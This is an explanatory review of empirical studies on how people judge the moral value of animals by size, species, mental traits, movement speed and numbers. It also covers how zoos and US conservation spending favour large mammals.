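Piazza and Loughnan conclude that people disregard an animal's intelligence when they eat that animal themselves. Their second study doesn't establish that intelligence matters less for pigs, because although the rise for pigs could be chance, so could the differences between the rises for the three animals. The third study found a clear difference between people's own reactions and the ones they predicted for John. People may be protecting their own habits, or they may overestimate how much a fact about pigs would affect someone else.

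Leach, Sutton and colleagues (2020), in *When is it wrong to eat animals?*, looked for the same exception in a larger sample and did not find it. They gave 318 British students a mock scientific article about either a fictitious animal or a pig, sheep, cow or chicken. The article said that the animal had all of 16 mental traits or none of them. Students gave food animals less moral standing overall, an average of 4.73 on a seven-point scale against 5.48 for fictitious ones, but having the traits raised the standing of both kinds by about the same amount. Evidence about animals' minds can therefore affect how much moral standing people give even to farm animals.

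The traits that most increased people's belief that an animal could feel also tended to increase its moral standing the most, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 16 traits. There was no such relationship for belief that the animal could think. Leach and colleagues then gave another 210 students 51 separate facts, each about a different fictitious animal. Sharing food, feeling pain and suffering were among the facts that mattered most, while staying calm, understanding new objects and copying yawns were among those that mattered least. Moral standing was still clearly correlated with feeling, at 0.56. Its correlation with thinking was 0.22, but the difference between the two correlations could have been due to chance.

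This seems to conflict with the alien experiment, where finer vision counted for more than finer emotional responses. But both species in the emotional pair already had good and bad moods, liked sweet berries and disliked the cold. They differed only in subtler ways, such as whether they would put up with more cold to get sweeter berries. Leach and colleagues compared animals that could feel pain with animals that could not, a much larger difference and one closer to the uncertainty about flies.

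In the alien experiments, people were generally more willing to save a species when its traits made it seem more conscious. Self-awareness was the exception. Participants saw hiding after being caught stealing as a sign of consciousness, but in Experiment 2 they did not value the aliens that hid any more than those that didn't.

The link also doesn't prove that beliefs about consciousness cause people to save one group over another. In the experiment on blood colour, Mazor and colleagues told half of the participants that all three species were equally conscious. If people favoured red blood only because it suggested consciousness, being told this should have weakened the preference. Instead, 29 of these 251 participants saved the red-blooded aliens, compared with 23 of the 251 who weren't told. People may have cared about humanlike blood for its own sake, or they may not have fully believed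 what they read.

### Calling an animal food

Changing how people classify an animal can also change how much they think it feels. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, told 80 Americans about Bennett's tree kangaroo, which lives in Papua New Guinea. There were four versions of the description:

- The first gave only general facts about the animal.
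- The second added that storms often knock tree kangaroos out of trees and kill them.
- In the third, local people collect and eat the ones that storms have killed.
- In the fourth, local people hunt and eat them.

The versions separate the effect of being food from the effects of dying and of being killed by humans. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how much a tree kangaroo would suffer if someone harmed it and how much it deserved moral treatment.

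People who had read that locals eat the tree kangaroo thought it would suffer less. Whether the locals hunted it or found it dead made no detectable difference, and reading that it died in a storm had no effect unless someone then ate it. Describing the animal as food correlated with perceived suffering at −0.40. None of the participants had been to Papua New Guinea, so they had no habit of eating tree kangaroos to defend.

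The effect on moral treatment was weaker (a correlation of −0.19) and could be due to chance. Bratanova and colleagues argue that the food label reduces concern by making the animal seem less able to suffer, and a statistical analysis of the two ratings supported this. But each person gave both ratings in the same sitting, so reduced concern could instead have made the animal seem less able to suffer.

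A tradition of eating the animal may matter too. *Why People Love Animals Yet Continue to Eat Them*, by Piazza, describes two unpublished studies in which 173 British participants read about a South American people cooking tapir or wild boar. Participants found killing the animal more acceptable when its meat was already part of a traditional meal than when someone had just proposed adding it.

For flies, "pest" is a more relevant label than "food". Bratanova and colleagues mention that this label could also draw attention to some of an animal's features and away from others, but they did not test it. Someone who thinks of a fly as a pest may think about dirt and disease rather than what the fly feels, and would do so whatever the fly's size.

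### Species against mental capacity

People might also value animals according to species, whatever they believe about the animals' minds. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) tested this by describing humans and chimpanzees with the same mental capacities. In the first study, 250 Americans read about humans with mental impairments and chimpanzees at two levels of ability. At the higher level, both had some language, made basic plans and felt emotions such as guilt. At the lower level, both acted mostly on instinct. All were equally capable of pain. Participants then decided who should get a life-saving medicine.

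Mental capacity affected whom people favoured, but for most it did not outweigh species. When a human and a chimpanzee both had the higher level of ability, 78 per cent of participants favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had the higher level and the human the lower, 66 per cent still favoured the human and 13.6 per cent the chimpanzee. A second study, with 253 people, included chimpanzees with enhanced abilities equal to or beyond those of a typical human. When the chimpanzee was the more capable of the two, 53.3 per cent favoured the human and 28.9 per cent the chimpanzee.

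Some of this preference seems to be loyalty to one's own kind. In another study, 394 participants decided how a rescuer should share food between trapped humans and trapped chimpanzees of similar ability. When the rescuer was human, 79 per cent said the humans should get the food, and when the rescuer was a chimpanzee, 60 per cent said the chimpanzees should. This loyalty can't explain why people favour a bear over a fly, because neither is human.

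A study with two imaginary alien species, Atlans and Bredlans, comes closer to the choice between a bear and a fly. Both species had minds as advanced as those of humans. When a human rescuer could help either an Atlan or a Bredlan, 95 per cent of participants said the rescuer should flip a coin. People seem not to rank other species when they have no reason to think one has more of a mind than the other, although these participants didn't know how large either species was.

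People don't treat aliens quite like animals, however, and this limits what the experiment on size can show. Caviola and colleagues asked 559 people to choose between humans and either monkeys or Atlans, this time telling some participants that Atlans typically had minds as basic as a monkey's. Averaged over four such choices, 85 per cent favoured the human over the monkey, but only 60 per cent favoured the human over an Atlan described this way. A later study with 249 people found the same pattern for harm. In that study, 57 per cent were willing to harm a monkey to help a human, and 35 per cent were willing to harm an Atlan. Participants rated monkeys and Atlans about equally for mental capacity and similarity to humans, so neither seems to explain the gap. They did think of monkeys more as animals than they did Atlans, and the researchers suspect a specific bias against animals. If this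 bias is stronger against small animals, an experiment on large and small aliens would not detect it.

Children seem to favour humans less than adults do. In *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 58 American and 94 Spanish children aged six to ten, and 64 American and 91 Spanish adults, heard or read a story about a magical snowfall that made some people and monkeys very smart and others much less smart. All of them could feel emotions and pain equally. Participants then imagined two sinking boats and chose which one to save, or answered "can't decide". In the table, −1 means everyone saved the first individual and 1 means everyone saved the second.

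| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart person or less smart monkey | −0.77 | 0.12 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| Smart person or equally smart monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less smart person or less smart monkey | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Smart person or monkey smarter than any person | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |
| Smart monkey or less smart monkey | −0.52 | −0.19 | −0.48 | −0.34 |

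In both countries, adults favoured the person over an equally smart monkey much more strongly than children did. The Spanish children were evidently paying attention to the story, not answering at random as scores near zero might suggest, because their score moved from −0.27 to 0.45 when the less smart monkey became one smarter than any person. American children gave less weight than American adults to differences in intelligence within a species, while Spanish children and adults did not clearly differ.

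Species mattered a great deal to the Spanish adults, but numbers could outweigh it. They scored −0.60, in favor of the person, when one smart person was weighed against one equally smart monkey, but 0.16, in favor of the monkeys, when there were five such monkeys.

These experiments suggest that people learn part of the ranking of animals as they grow up. But all the animals were monkeys, so the results don't show whether children also see a smaller difference in value between a bear and a fly than adults do. The children were tested face to face or by video call, while the American adults read the questions online, which could account for some of the gap between the two groups.

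### Speed of movement

Small animals often move in ways that look unlike human movement, which might make them seem mindless. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner proposed in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* that people see more mind in things that move at about human speed. They first asked 240 people to rate how fast various things moved and how much each appeared to have a mind. The things were plants, a rock and animals including houseflies, sloths, hummingbirds, rabbits and horses. The more a thing's speed differed from human speed, whether faster or slower, the less mind people saw in it. The average correlation ranged from −0.44 to −0.63 across the three groups of participants.

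Across the 17 nonhuman animals, brain weight did not predict how much mind people attributed to them. Since large animals tend to have heavier brains, this is some evidence against the idea that people judge an animal's mind by its body size alone. But the sample was small, and the researchers chose the animals partly because some were unusually fast or slow.

In three further studies, the researchers changed the speed themselves:

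- They showed 63 students films of robots, animated shapes and toy figures at slow, medium or fast speed. The students saw the most mind at medium speed, which was close to human movement, and the least at fast speed.
- They showed 49 students films of pedestrians walking at about half, equal to or one and a half times the local average speed. Pedestrians at the average speed seemed to have the most mind.
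- They showed 94 students a purple blob eating a car, a bicycle and a stop sign. The blob always moved at the same speed, but the people in the background moved faster, slower or at the same speed as the blob. Students saw the most mind in the blob when its speed matched theirs.

The last study is the cleverest, because every student saw the blob do the same things. But its effect was the weakest, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings, compared with 15 per cent in the study of robots and toys.

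The effect may not be specific to judgements about minds. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, found that people walking at an average speed also received more positive and fewer negative judgements in general. Observers may like people who move normally and so credit them with more of every good quality, including intelligence.

If the effect carries over to insects, a fly has two disadvantages unrelated to its weight. It darts about faster than people can easily follow, and people may like it less because it moves strangely. Participants who read about the aliens in the fire had no such clues, because they weren't told how the small aliens moved. Showing people the same fly at normal speed and in slow motion would test whether speed matters, because the fly's size, species and brain would stay the same.

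## Studies of how people weigh numbers of animals

In *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* (2019), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander asked people on the social network Tumblr how many animals of various kinds have the same moral value as one adult human. Fifty people answered. For each animal, he compared the median answer with the number of animals whose cortical neurons add up to a human's. The two numbers were close for most animals. For example, it takes 53 cows to match a human's cortical neurons, and the median answer was 50 cows.

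The neuron figures were rough. Alexander estimated the cow's from similar ruminants and used the figure for the chicken's wild ancestor in place of the chicken's. Lobsters have no cortex, so their figure must come from neurons elsewhere in the body. The respondents were also unusual, since 42 per cent were vegetarian and 80 per cent had heard the argument that eating beef kills fewer animals than eating chicken. Even a perfect match between neuron counts and their answers would show only what people believe, not whether multiplying by neuron count is a good way to compare welfare. Rethink Priorities examines that proposal separately.

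The big exception was lobsters. Respondents thought 4,000 of them were worth a human, while the neuron count implied 160,000. A correspondent suggested to Alexander that people assume lobsters are fairly advanced because they are so big. That fits the smallness bias that Vinding suspects in people's answers about lobsters and ants, but nobody in Alexander's survey rated an ant, so the answers can't confirm that bias.

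### Why a second survey disagreed

A commenter on the blog, who goes by Tibbar, repeated the survey with 263 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The new medians were far lower. One human was worth one elephant, three cows, 25 chickens or 60 lobsters. Alexander partly retracted his claim.

Tibbar paid three cents per survey, or about $1.20 an hour, so some people may have typed whatever was quickest. About 12 per cent gave every animal the same value. When Tibbar kept only the half of respondents whose answers varied most between species, the medians rose to 20 cows, 200 chickens and 1,000 lobsters, much nearer to Alexander's. But people who write large numbers will have more varied answers, so this selection would have raised the medians even if everyone had answered carefully.

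Rethink Priorities then surveyed 526 people in the United States through the same marketplace, at a median rate of $8 an hour, and published a full account in 2023. Respondents could say that no number of a given animal was worth a human, and between 18.3 and 31.6 per cent did so, depending on the animal. The medians are close to Alexander's if these answers are counted as higher than any number, and close to Tibbar's if they are left out.

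| Animal | Number with a human's cortical neurons | Alexander | Rethink Priorities, refusals counted | Rethink Priorities, refusals left out | Tibbar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster | 160,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 75 | 60 |
| Chicken | 320 | 500 | 1,000 | 50 | 25 |
| Cow | 53 | 50 | 50 | 6 | 3 |
| Pig | 38 | 35 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Elephant | 2.9 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chimpanzee | 2.6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

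In Slate Star Codex's *Update To Partial Retraction Of Animal Value And Neuron Number*, Alexander explains why the two earlier surveys differed. He had told his own respondents that if they thought an animal could not be compared with a human, they could leave the question blank or type 99999, which he would read as "basically infinity". The link to his form was broken when Tibbar ran the second survey, so Tibbar's respondents never saw this option, and only seven of their answers amounted to a refusal.

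This explains the numbers, but not what happened in Tibbar's survey to people who would have refused. Rethink Priorities suggests that some may have dropped out at the opening question, which asked whether animals have moral value, and others may have typed "1" throughout to finish and get paid.

### How the method changes the exchange rate

A study's result can depend heavily on how the answers are analyzed. In an invented example, seven people say how many chickens are worth one human, and their answers are 1, 1, 5, 50, 1,000, "no number" and "no number".

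| Method | Chickens equal to one human |
|---|---|
| Mean of the five numbers | 211 |
| Median, with refusals counted as higher than any number | 50 |
| Median of the five numbers | 5 |
| Mean value of a chicken, with refusals counted as zero | 3 |

For the last row, each answer is converted to the value of one chicken as a share of a human: 1, 1, 0.2, 0.02, 0.001, 0 and 0. The average is about 0.32, so roughly three chickens equal a human. Of the four results, the mean of the original numbers is the most sensitive to extreme answers. If the person who answered 1,000 had typed a million instead, it would rise from 211 to about 200,000, and the other three results would barely change. In the real survey the highest answer for every animal was at least a million billion, so a mean would have depended almost entirely on the largest answers.

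Leaving out refusals means that the medians for two animals describe different groups of people, because different numbers of people refuse for different animals. Rethink Priorities gives an extreme example. If 95 per cent of people refused to put any number on lobsters, the median would describe only the 5 per cent who value lobsters most. Counting refusals as infinitely high numbers avoids this, but it assumes that everyone who refused thinks animals are worth very little, when some may think that lives can't be compared at all.

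The median also does not describe a typical person. For chickens it was 1,000, but two-fifths of respondents gave 100 or fewer, and another two-fifths gave at least 10,000 or refused. Depending on the animal, between 14.1 and 32.8 per cent of respondents set one animal equal to one human. Women were more likely to do this than men. Alexander came to see the median as a fragile balance between people who think every life is worth the same and people who answer with a long string of nines.

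The match with neuron counts was also less impressive than it seemed. Rethink Priorities replaced the median values with ranks from 1 to 6, and these correlated with neuron counts at least as strongly. So the correlation shows that people put the six animals in roughly the order of their neuron counts, but it gives little reason to think that the values they gave track neurons. With only six animals, many other traits would produce much the same order.

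Body mass would not explain these answers. A cow weighs several times as much as a person, so weighting by body mass would make one cow worth several people, which few respondents can have believed. Respondents also valued cows and pigs about equally, and elephants and chimpanzees about equally, despite large differences in weight. Size might still explain why chickens and lobsters came last, but they are also the two animals on the list least like humans.

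It is hard to know how seriously respondents meant their numbers. One reader of the Rethink Priorities write-up pointed out that the average American eats more than 1,000 chickens in a lifetime, which by the median answer are worth more than one human life. David Moss, one of its two authors, replied that people often express concern for animals in the abstract but act against it. He and his co-author expected people to value animals less if they had to choose between saving one human and some number of animals.

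### Killing ten to save a hundred

If people simply added up lives, they would accept killing ten animals to save eleven of the same species. The moral weight of each animal would make no difference because it is the same on both sides, so the choice is a good test of whether people add up lives at all.

Most people refuse to make this kind of trade with humans. In a well-known thought experiment, few would push one person off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five. Philosophers use the term "deontological constraint" for a rule against harming someone even for a better outcome. Robert Nozick discussed, without fully endorsing, the idea that such constraints protect only people, while for animals we should do whatever produces the most good overall, a position he summed up as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it would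 be permissible to kill one chicken to save five others.

Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, tested whether ordinary people think this way. They analysed answers from 905 of the 918 Americans they recruited. Each participant read about a virus that would kill 100 individuals of one species. Researchers could find a vaccine only by infecting ten healthy individuals of the same species, which would die. Participants rated infecting the ten from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right), and rated how much the victims would suffer from 1 to 9. They also gave the smallest number of lives saved that would justify killing ten, or answered that it was never right.

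Kahane and Caviola, in *Are the Folk Utilitarian About Animals?*, add the average of these minimum numbers, after limiting the influence of extreme answers.

| Species | Rating | Never right | Median minimum | Average minimum | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% | 100 | 201 | 7.91 |
| Pandas | 4.33 | 34% | 50 | 64 | 7.33 |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% | 50 | 60 | 7.04 |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% | 50 | 59 | 7.01 |
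| Chimpanzees | about 4.6 | 30% | 45 | 53 | 7.20 |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% | 50 | 51 | 6.79 |

(The article prints 4.35 for chimpanzees, the same as for dogs, but its comparisons between species imply about 4.6.)

People were much more willing to sacrifice animals than humans, but they did not just add up lives. Even among those who thought that saving enough squirrels could justify killing ten, the median number required was 50, when eleven would have been enough to save more lives than were lost. The story mentioned 100 lives saved, which may have raised their answers.

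Squirrels are by far the smallest animals in the study, and the researchers included them partly for that reason. But more people ruled out killing squirrels than ruled out killing chimpanzees or pigs, and squirrels also did slightly better on the average minimum. People expected a squirrel to suffer about as much as a dog.

The evidence that squirrels get more protection is weaker than the evidence that they don't get less. The differences between the ratings for squirrels, chimpanzees and pigs were small enough to be due to chance. With about 150 people per species, the gap between 39 and 25 per cent would probably not be chance if it were the only comparison, but the five animals make ten possible pairs, which makes a gap that large more likely to appear by chance in at least one of them. The result also doesn't show that people would save a squirrel before a chimpanzee, because nobody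 had to choose between them. A person could think that squirrels matter very little and still object to killing healthy ones.

### Weak rules all the way down

Kahane and Caviola conclude that people apply weaker deontological constraints to animals than to humans. On this view, which they call multi-level weighted deontology, every kind of being has some protection against being sacrificed for others of its kind, but kinds that people value less have less protection.

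In another of their studies, 557 people judged whether it was right to harm or destroy ten of something to save 100. The average rating was 3.28 for humans, 4.70 for dogs and pigs, and 5.83 for paintings and chairs. Even for objects, 155 of 177 people did not call the act absolutely right, though careless answers may explain part of this. Participants also agreed that one chair is less valuable than two, agreed slightly when asked the same about pigs, and strongly disagreed about humans. So people seem more comfortable adding up the value of pigs than of humans.

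For very simple animals, Kahane and Caviola expect the protection to be so weak that people would simply compare the numbers killed and saved. If they are right, most people would accept killing ten flies to save eleven. They did not test this, and the squirrel results are a reason not to assume that protection keeps falling as animals get smaller.

An average rating in the middle of the scale could also be misleading, because it could come from many people who each accept a weak constraint or from a mixture of people who forbid all such killing and people who just count lives. Kahane and Caviola acknowledge that some participants were at either extreme. But only a small minority showed no reluctance at all to sacrifice animals, so a simple split between these two groups can't explain the whole result.

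When killing members of one species would save members of another, the number saved often made no difference. Of 142 people, 83.8 per cent said it would never be right to kill ten humans to save pigs, however many pigs were saved. Only 4.2 per cent approved of killing ten humans to save 100 pigs, while 85.9 per cent approved of killing ten pigs to save 100 humans. But 46.5 per cent also said it would never be right to kill ten humans to save other humans, so some were objecting to the killing, whoever benefited. The results therefore do not prove that most people think no number of pigs could matter as much as ten people.

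People give animals low moral standing partly for reasons other than how much they think animals suffer. Kahane and Caviola describe a study in which 203 people judged the vaccine dilemma for either puppies or human patients who had permanently lost the capacity for pleasure and pain. The average rating was 3.80 for sacrificing puppies and 3.10 for sacrificing patients, so people protected the patients more, even though they knew only the puppies could suffer.

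Most of these choices were imaginary, but students at Oxford University behaved similarly when they thought the stakes were real. The researchers told 208 students that the university planned painful medical experiments on 50 infants or 50 young pigs, to help thousands of others of the same species. Students could give part of their £3 payment to a group that opposed the plan. They gave an average of 52p when the subjects were infants and 21p when the subjects were pigs.

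People may also give more weight to numbers when the choice is real. Caviola and colleagues cite an experiment by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), who showed participants two cages of mice wired to a shock machine. Five mice in one cage would get a painful shock unless the participant pressed a button, which would send the shock to a single mouse in the other cage. Of those who faced the cages, 84 per cent pressed the button, while 66 per cent of those who only imagined the choice said they would. But most people also accept pressing a button to redirect harm when the victims are human, so the result doesn't show that people treat mice differently from humans.

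### Reluctance to harm and the wish to save more

People might accept killing ten pigs to save 100 because they mind killing pigs less, or because they care more about saving the larger number when the animals are pigs. A single rating can't separate these explanations. Caviola and colleagues used process dissociation, which compares two kinds of dilemma. In one, harming a few saves more. In the other, the harm makes things worse overall, as in killing five to save one, but the person doing it gains something, such as money.

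Someone who cares about outcomes will condemn the second kind of harm more than the first. Someone who is simply reluctant to harm will condemn both. The researchers turned each person's ratings into a probability of condemning the act, so that a rating of 1 became 100 per cent, 4 became 50 per cent and 7 became zero, and then calculated two scores:

concern for outcomes = P(condemn harm that makes things worse) − P(condemn harm that saves more)

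reluctance to harm = P(condemn harm that saves more) ÷ (1 − concern for outcomes)

Applying the formulas to the average ratings for each group gives a rough idea of the result.

| | Humans | Pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Condemn harm that makes things worse | 0.890 | 0.712 |
| Condemn harm that saves more | 0.645 | 0.377 |
| Concern for outcomes | 0.245 | 0.335 |
| Reluctance to harm | 0.85 | 0.57 |

The researchers calculated the scores separately for each of 113 participants. Reluctance to harm was more than one standard deviation weaker for pigs. Concern for outcomes was somewhat higher for pigs, but the difference could have been due to chance. People therefore accept sacrificing pigs mainly because they are less reluctant to harm them. The study found no good evidence that people are keener to save the larger number when the lives are pigs' lives, but it was too small to rule this out.

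Participants who gave more moral weight to species membership itself were less reluctant to harm pigs (correlation −0.65), as measured by a questionnaire from *The Moral Standing of Animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2018). For reluctance to harm humans, the correlation was only −0.17 and could be due to chance.

### When more animals make no difference

In all the studies described so far, people responded to numbers at least to some extent, but in others they barely responded. The standard example of this scope insensitivity is an experiment on migratory birds by William Desvousges and colleagues, published in 1993. Birds were landing on ponds of waste oil and dying, and nets over the ponds would keep them out. The researchers told separate groups that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and asked how much they would pay for the nets.

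| Birds saved | Average offer | Offer per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

The number of birds rose a hundredfold, but the average offer rose by only a tenth. An exchange rate based on these offers would be meaningless, because it would make a bird in the smallest group worth about 90 times as much as a bird in the largest.

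One explanation, from Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, is that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and decide how much to pay based on their feelings about that image. The image is the same whether there are 2,000 birds or 200,000. Schkade and Payne (1994) had people think aloud while answering a version of the bird question, and many gave reasons that had little to do with the number of birds, such as wanting to pay a fair share of the cost or to express concern for the environment in general. People who answer this way may still think that 200,000 deaths are far worse than 2,000.

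The study has had strong critics. Exxon paid for it after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when the company had an interest in discrediting surveys that put a price on environmental damage. The economist Michael Hanemann objected that the questionnaire also described the birds as "much less than 1 per cent", "less than 1 per cent" and "about 2 per cent" of the whole population. Anyone who paid attention to these phrases would have seen three small quantities. Richard Carson, reviewing later surveys of this type in 1997, found that most of them detected higher offers for larger benefits, but such offers need not rise in proportion to the benefit. Someone who pays $10 to save 2,000 birds and $15 to save 200,000 offers more for the larger group but pays only a small fraction as much per bird.

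Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, tested whether feelings are responsible. They asked people how much they would donate to save either one panda or four, showing each panda as a cute photograph to some participants and as a dot to others. Participants who saw dots offered much more for four pandas than for one, while those who saw photographs offered about the same for either. Hsee and Rottenstreich concluded that people who value something by feeling respond to its presence but pay little attention to its amount, while people who value it by calculation respond to the amount.

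This could matter a great deal for comparisons between large and small animals. A single bear can hold people's attention, which a single fly rarely does. If people judge the bear by feeling, adding more bears may not raise their concern much, and adding flies may not raise it either unless they stop to calculate. But four is a small number and pandas are among the most appealing animals, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would respond to a million insects.

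People can also feel less compassion as the number in need grows. Earlier work on this effect had concentrated on humans, so Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues (2013) tested it with animals in *Compassion Fade and the Challenge of Environmental Conservation*. They found it only among people who did not consider themselves environmentalists, so it is not a fixed limit on how people can feel about large numbers.

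There is now doubt about a related finding, reported in many studies, that people give more to help one identified person than to help a large group. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated a classic experiment with about a thousand people and hypothetical donations, and found little or no effect. They did not test animals, but their result is a reason to repeat the panda and compassion studies with large samples too.

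### Children, adults and sinking boats

Each person in the bird survey saw only one number, and a number like 2,000 birds is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Wilks et al. (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, showed every participant a range of numbers. They told 207 children aged five to nine and 222 American adults to imagine that two boats were sinking and only one could be saved. Either one boat held one human and the other held 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs or pigs, or one boat held one animal and the other held several humans. Participants could also answer "can't decide".

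| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| One human or one dog | 35% human, 28% dog | 85% human, 8% dog |
| One human or one pig | 57% human, 18% pig | 93% human, 3% pig |
| One human or 100 dogs | 71% dogs | 61% human |
| One human or 100 pigs | 53% pigs | 77% human |

(The figures for 100 pigs are from Kahane and Caviola's account of the study.)

The share of children who saved the dogs rose from 28 per cent for one dog to 71 per cent for 100. Numbers mattered less to the adults, most of whom still saved a single human over 100 dogs. Many of these adults might save the dogs if there were more than 100, and others may think that no number would be enough. The study can't distinguish the two groups because it didn't test larger numbers.

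The adults' answers also match what Rethink Priorities expected of concrete choices. In its survey, about half of respondents said that 50 pigs or fewer had the same moral value as one human. Those respondents should choose to save 100 pigs over one human, but at most 23 per cent of the adults given the boat dilemma did so. Both samples were Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, so differences between the participants probably don't explain the whole gap. People seem to give animals more value when they write down a number than when saving the animals means letting a person drown.

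Children and adults had similar beliefs about how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, so those beliefs don't explain why the two groups chose differently. Children who had regular contact with dogs leaned slightly towards saving dogs over humans, while the other children leaned slightly towards saving humans.

A child might also just pick the bigger number, so Wilks et al. asked participants to choose between one human and ten plates. Excluding the children who picked the plates changed the results little, and children still favoured humans less than adults did when each boat held one individual. In a smaller study, 61 children and 64 adults predicted what "Mr. X", a man who always does the right thing, would do. The same gap appeared, so the children were probably not just saying which animals they liked.

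Later work supports the finding for choices between one human and one animal, but less clearly for larger numbers. In the study with the magical snowfall, Caviola and colleagues found no clear difference between Spanish children and adults when the choice was between one person and five monkeys. When the choice was between one clever monkey and five less clever ones, adults tended to save the five. The children were about evenly split, which is odd if children care more about numbers than adults do. The researchers note that children may tend to treat both sides of any such dilemma equally. They also mention a Polish study in which children again favoured humans over animals less than adults did.

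These results don't show how children weigh small animals. Dogs and pigs are both fairly large, and Wilks et al. say that people might respond differently to smaller or scarier species. They included one choice with a small animal, between one human and ten worms, but they treated it as a test of whether children had understood the task and counted saving the worms as a wrong answer.

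## What zoos keep and what conservation donors fund

Most of the choices in the surveys and experiments were imaginary. Zoos and conservation groups spend real money when they choose between large and small animals, and they often favour the large ones. Several of their reasons have nothing to do with how bad an animal's death is.

### Which mammals zoos keep

*Mammalian Collection on Noah's Ark* (Frynta, Šimková and colleagues, 2013) draws on a database covering more than 800 zoos and aquariums in 76 countries. In January 2011, these institutions held 179,868 mammals, not counting domestic animals and hybrids. These mammals belonged to 1,048 species, about a fifth of all mammal species. The researchers sorted mammals into 123 groups, mostly families such as cats, bears and giraffes. For each group they calculated the average body weight and the relative brain size, which compares an animal's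 brain weight with what is typical for a mammal of that body weight.

To measure beauty, the researchers had each of 314 Czech volunteers, mostly university students, rank 123 pictures, one for each animal group, from most to least beautiful. The pictures had white backgrounds, and the researchers scaled them so that all the animals looked about the same size. They made four sets of pictures, using different species where they could, so that a group's score would not depend on one flattering picture.

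Large mammals still tended to rank highest. The top ten groups were red pandas, cats, koalas, bears, giraffes, elephants, horses, kangaroos, skunks and deer, with bears fourth. The bottom ten were mostly small burrowing animals with tiny eyes, such as marsupial moles and mole-rats. The volunteers can't have been responding to how big the animals looked, but they could recognise an elephant and would have known its real size. Large mammals may also have other features that people like, such as visible eyes. Red pandas, koalas and skunks ranked high without being large, and the main family of African and Asian monkeys came only 94th, so neither size nor kinship with humans is enough to explain which mammals people find beautiful.

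The table shows how each trait was related to what zoos keep.

| Measure | Larger body | More beautiful | Larger relative brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group's species found in any zoo | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Number of zoos keeping each species | Higher | Higher | No clear effect |
| Number of animals per zoo | Lower | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Total zoo population of each species | Higher, but not after allowing for shared ancestry | Higher | No clear effect |

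The last row needs some explanation. Related families share inherited traits, so they are not independent evidence. Suppose zoos keep many deer, giraffes and cattle, which are all large, only because all three families inherited a tendency to live in herds. Each family would then look like separate evidence that zoos prefer large animals, even though one inherited habit explains all three.

Frynta and colleagues dealt with this by checking, at each fork in the mammal family tree, whether the branch with larger animals also tended to have larger zoo populations. A trait that a whole branch inherited then counts once, at the fork, instead of once for every family that has it.

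Beauty still predicted total population under this method, but body size did not. Size still predicted whether zoos keep a species at all, how many zoos keep it and how many animals each zoo has. More zoos keep a large species but each has fewer of them, which may be why size had no clear effect on the total.

Zoos keep large animals despite the cost. Frynta and colleagues cite evidence that an animal's food needs rise with roughly the 0.72 power of its weight. For an animal 1,000 times as heavy as another:

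1,000^0.72 ≈ 145 times the food

The researchers suggest that large animals pay for themselves by attracting visitors. Visitors can see a giraffe from a distance but may never find a mouse in its enclosure. A zoo manager could therefore choose the giraffe while believing that the two animals' lives matter equally. Being chosen isn't clearly good for the giraffe, and someone who gave giraffes great moral weight might object to keeping them in zoos at all.

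### Public money for endangered species

Government spending on conservation also favours large animals, even though governments don't need to sell tickets. Metrick and Weitzman (1996), in *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation*, studied which species the US government protects and how much it spends on each. They found that "visceral" traits, such as physical size and how far people consider a species a "higher form of life", influenced these decisions much more than "scientific" traits, such as the risk of extinction. In a 1994 version, *Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation*, they also reported that more money went to animals at lower risk of extinction. They gave the grizzly bear as an example of a charismatic species that received a lot of attention although it was not especially endangered.

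Borck, in *Decision-Making in Endangered Species Management*, repeated the analysis with spending on 289 protected vertebrates from 1989 to 1997. In his basic model, spending rises with the 0.655 power of body length when taxonomic class and risk of extinction stay the same. If one species is ten times as long as another:

10^0.655 ≈ 4.5 times the money

An animal ten times as long as another of the same shape is about 1,000 times as heavy, so spending rises far more slowly than body mass. When Borck also controlled for political influence and conflicts with economic development, a species ten times as long received about 2.7 times as much money.

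Borck points out that large animals may cost more to save. A bear needs far more land than a toad, so an agency that valued both species equally might still spend more on the bear. This objection does not apply in the same way to his results on which species get legal protection. Longer animals were more likely to get protection, but the effect disappeared when he left out species protected before 1982, the year Congress told officials to consider only scientific criteria. After 1982, birds and mammals were still more likely to get protection than equally threatened fish, and amphibians were less likely.

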